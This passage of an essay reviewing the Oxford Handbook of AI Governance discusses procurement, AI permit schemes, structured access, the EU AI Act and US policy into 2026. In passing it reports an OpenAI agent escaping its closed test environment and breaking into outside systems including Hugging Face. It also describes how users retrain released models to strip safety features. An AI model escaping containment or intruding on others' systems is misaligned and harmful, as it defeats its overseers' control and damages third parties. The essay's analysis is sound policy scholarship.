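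Coglianese and Lai also reply that machine learning may make government more accountable because its goals must be stated with mathematical precision. A precise goal does make a trade-off easier to inspect. If the heating agency treats a wrongful refusal as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, anyone who sees that number can object to it. But a precise number can still be wrong, and the goal may leave out values such as dignity because nobody knows how to measure them. Nearly half of the employees in Chen's survey had a similar doubt.

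A reasonable procedure would treat legal rights as fixed limits and use public values to guide the remaining choices. The heating agency could not remove a right of appeal to save time, but it could ask the public how much delay to accept for additional checks. It should ask before signing a contract and publish the answer.

### Whether the approach reaches AI companies

Many agencies buy AI instead of building it. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, writes that AI is worsening older problems, including the difficulty of overseeing purchased technology. An agency can decide what it wants from a product, but the developer may already have chosen the training data, the safeguards and much of the system's behaviour.

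US courts have been reluctant to allow private bodies to make government decisions when those bodies might put their own interests first. Coglianese and Lai think this concern doesn't fit machine learning well, because an algorithm optimises whatever objective its operators define. Their argument depends on responsible operators and active government oversight. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, which a company trains for many customers. The heating agency could set the model's task, but it probably couldn't inspect or change the training.

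The agency's strongest tool is the contract. It could refuse to buy a system unless the contract provides information about the data, a right to independent audits and a way to correct errors. It would need staff who know what to ask for. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2026) include among their core principles that agencies should gain more technical expertise through public hiring and collaboration with other sectors. A large national government could impose such terms more easily than one county, though counties could buy together.

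Contracts still don't cover what companies do for other customers. Some of the solutions that Chen, Ahn and Wang collected from the literature go further, such as regulation and an industry-wide approach with government involvement. These need legislatures and regulators, since no single agency can adopt them.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* considers how the public could challenge companies' decisions about developing and using AI, as a safeguard for interests the decision-makers overlooked. This would extend Chen's emphasis on participation to AI developers, who make many of the important choices. The challenges would make little difference unless companies responded to them, and companies have less reason to respond than an elected government does, unless the law requires it.

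Accountability is even harder when more than one government has a claim on a system. According to the University of Nebraska at Omaha, Chen's current work includes a project on "cross-sovereignty software accountability", with US National Science Foundation funding for October 2023 to September 2026.

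## How was the handbook received, and how well has it aged?

Two scholars reviewed the handbook in academic journals. Kevin Macnish, in *Computer Law & Security Review*, called it "a fair starting point" for understanding how people in different disciplines see AI governance, and recommended it to undergraduates and to academics new to the field. He found many of the chapters clear and well written, and thought they would make readers think and lead them to further research.

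These remarks come from an extract on the publisher's page for Bullock and colleagues' handbook. Publishers choose extracts to sell books, so this one doesn't show what Macnish criticised. Even so, the praise is measured, since "fair" is a mild word and Macnish refers to "many" chapters rather than all.

The other review, by Vahid Nick Pay, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2025 (volume 40, pages 1975–1977). PhilArchive's record of it dates from June 2024, two months after the book's launch. The review has no abstract, and the publisher does not quote it. In the only other endorsement on the publisher's page, which did not come from a journal, Thomas Schürmann of Delphi Nexus Stack calls the handbook a "must-read".

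Macnish's recommendation makes the handbook's age more important. A specialist will notice when a chapter has fallen behind events, but an undergraduate may not.

### Chapters written before ChatGPT

At least three chapters were complete before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toby Shevlane's dates from January of that year, Chen and Ahn's from February and Brian Higgins's from March. Others went online in 2023, but their arguments were not necessarily new. Acemoglu's essay, for example, existed in draft in 2021.

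Authors may have been able to revise their chapters for print, but the publisher's page lists no revisions, so it is still safer to rely on the online dates.

Examples can go out of date quickly. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) uses GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, as his main example. He reports that OpenAI wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots with it, but would probably accept a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. Ten months later, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot. Shevlane's argument still holds, because he stresses that a developer can change its rules over time, but a newcomer could easily mistake the old rules for current ones.

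### Permits for AI systems

Higgins (2022), in *Legal Elements of an AI Regulatory Permit Program*, describes how a national permit system could work. Government officials would allow a company to operate an AI system commercially only if the system met technical and other standards. The company would also have to show that it could keep risks at an acceptable level while following conditions specific to its permit.

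Higgins models the system partly on existing US permit and approval schemes. He compares it with a proposed approval process for AI medical devices and with the European Commission's draft AI rules, and finds that differences in enforcement could greatly affect how much the rules reduce risk.

American policy has since moved away from this idea and then back towards it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recalls that OpenAI once openly supported licensing for powerful models, but that the federal government later opposed even state attempts to regulate them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

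The order makes participation voluntary, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model that same month. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Three major bills now before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table sets the bills' main features beside Higgins's permits.

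| Proposal | What it would require | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins's permits | A permit before an AI system operates in commerce, with conditions that continue afterwards | Government administrators |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
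| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Compliance with government safety standards, and tests before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, is the closest to Higgins's proposal. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. It covers only advanced models, whereas Higgins starts from any AI technology that could seriously threaten human rights or the public interest, which might include a fairly simple hiring tool.

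The SAFE AI Act addresses harm that an AI system can cause before its developer would need a permit to bring it to market. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. One of the two models it used was an internal prototype, so a regulator that waited for the company to bring a product to market would have acted too late.

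Approval rules could also face challenges in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks, considers restrictions on releasing models unlikely to raise an equal protection problem. It finds a procedural due process objection more plausible. A company refused a permit could ask what standard it had failed to meet and how to appeal. Published standards, like those Higgins describes, would make that question easier to answer.

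There is no evidence that Higgins influenced any of the bills. He drew on permit schemes that American lawmakers already knew, which is enough to explain the resemblance. His chapter is still useful for reading the bills because they differ most in enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding standards, while the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

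### Who gets access to powerful models

Shevlane's chapter is about how a developer can let people use an AI system without giving them the means to misuse it. If the developer publishes the trained model as a file, users can copy it and retrain it to remove its safety features, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and let people use it remotely, without giving them the file.

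Structured access therefore needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers or limiting how many requests each can make. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building a copy.

Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a replacement online had a fully working model that could still produce offensive text.

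Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 closely resembles what Shevlane described. The company warned that the model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, and gave it only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is a form of the tiered access he recommends, and it gave defenders a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that there was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Caution was therefore justified, though the case for it was weaker on finding flaws.

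This does not show that Anthropic took the idea from the handbook, because AI companies were already practising structured access when Shevlane wrote about it. He presents OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 as an early example. His contribution was to name the practice, explain why it works and suggest how to extend it.

He also anticipates the main political objection, that structured access gives AI companies too much power. He replies that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no say over how others do. He adds that wider access doesn't necessarily make people more equal. For example, if handcuffs became widely available, the police would benefit most, because they have the legal authority to make arrests. He thinks the better answer is for governments or independent bodies to set standards for which capabilities developers should offer, in what form and to whom. He expects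 legal backing to make decisions about access more legitimate and uniform.

The US government did become involved, but without public standards. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it did not think this should become the long-term default. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the government was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases.

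CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about the "trusted partner" programme, through which companies get advanced models before the public. Conner pointed out that, a month later, it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

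Shevlane was right that governments could take over decisions about access, but their involvement does not remove the problem of accountability. Whether an AI developer or an official cuts off a company's access to a model, the company can't easily contest the decision if it doesn't know the criteria.

### The European Union's AI Act

Charlotte Stix's chapter, *The Ghost of AI Governance Past, Present, and Future*, covers AI governance in the European Union. She knew the subject firsthand. *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents* lists her as coordinator of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence.

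Her subject changed more than Higgins's or Shevlane's because the EU was still writing the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the member states gave final approval in May 2024, a month after the handbook appeared in print. Even the printed chapter was therefore too early to describe how the adopted law worked.

The Act changed substantially between proposal and adoption. The Commission's proposal focused on how AI is used, with the strictest duties for uses such as screening job applicants. That approach suits a system with one purpose, but a general-purpose model may draft a letter for one customer and help another choose whom to hire. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act to deal with generative models, according to CSIS. The adopted version has separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, and further duties for models that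 pose systemic risks. The EU has since amended the Act again.

Stix's chapter is therefore a better source for how European policy developed than for what the law now requires. Companies need the current text of the Act to know their duties. But because Stix worked on the earlier policy, students may still learn more from the chapter than from the Act about why the EU first regulated AI by its uses.

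### What the chapter list leaves out

None of the handbook's forty-nine chapter titles mentions general-purpose models, generative AI, autonomous agents or AI that does AI research. Titles are an imperfect guide, since Shevlane writes at length about GPT-3 and Dafoe discusses the loss of control over advanced systems. But the book gives these subjects little space, while five chapters cover particular domestic uses of AI.

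Oxford University Press covers generative AI in a separate volume, *The Oxford Handbook on the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*. In one chapter, *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider how regulators should write requirements for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Regulators could set a broad principle, such as requiring these systems to be safe and secure, or specify exactly what a developer must do. They would face the same choice when setting standards for a permit system like Higgins's.

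Agents raise problems that are harder to fit into the existing chapters. An agent can take a series of actions by itself, including on other people's computers, and those people may not know who is responsible for it. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion on the 16th, before it knew where the agent had come from, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on the 21st.

Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) reviews one possible remedy, a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents. It also considers registering the most advanced models. Hadfield thinks most work on AI governance concentrates on what the rules should be and gives too little attention to the legal machinery for making and applying them. The handbook is less open to that criticism than most such work because its third section is about building a regulatory "ecosystem", but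 none of that section's six chapters is specifically about agents.

The use of AI to do AI research is another gap. If AI systems speed up the development of newer ones, regulators may have less time to assess each one. The SAFE AI Act would let a government body limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the body ban fully automated AI research. Higgins's permits apply when a system enters commerce, so they would not directly control how a company used AI in its own laboratory.

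### Whether lasting concepts are enough

A defender of the handbook could reply that no printed book can keep up with AI, and that a reference work should supply concepts that outlast particular products. Some of the handbook's concepts have done so. Dobbe's chapter on system safety predates the July incident but is useful for investigating it. OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled safeguards during the test, so an investigator following Dobbe would examine the company's decisions and the design of the test environment as well as the models.

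Matthijs Maas's chapter on "sociotechnical change" also supports the defence. A regulator who watches for changes in AI's uses and impacts does not have to start again whenever companies adopt a new technical design. Maas has continued to use the idea in a later book for the same publisher. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* describes that book as dealing partly with such changes. His return to the idea is only modest evidence of its value, since scholars often build on their earlier work.

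Older laws can remain important too. In an extract reproduced in The Living Library's *Introduction to the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, the introduction to Oxford's generative AI handbook concludes that established legal frameworks currently regulate generative AI more tightly and effectively than the new ones. If so, a chapter on privacy is not obsolete just because its author finished it before ChatGPT's release.

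The defence is convincing for chapters that explain a value or a way of analysing problems, but less convincing where the technology has created a practical problem that older concepts do not solve. The handbook's chapter on accountability may help a reader decide what OpenAI owed Hugging Face after the intrusion. But during the five days before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face first needed a way to find out whose agent was responsible.
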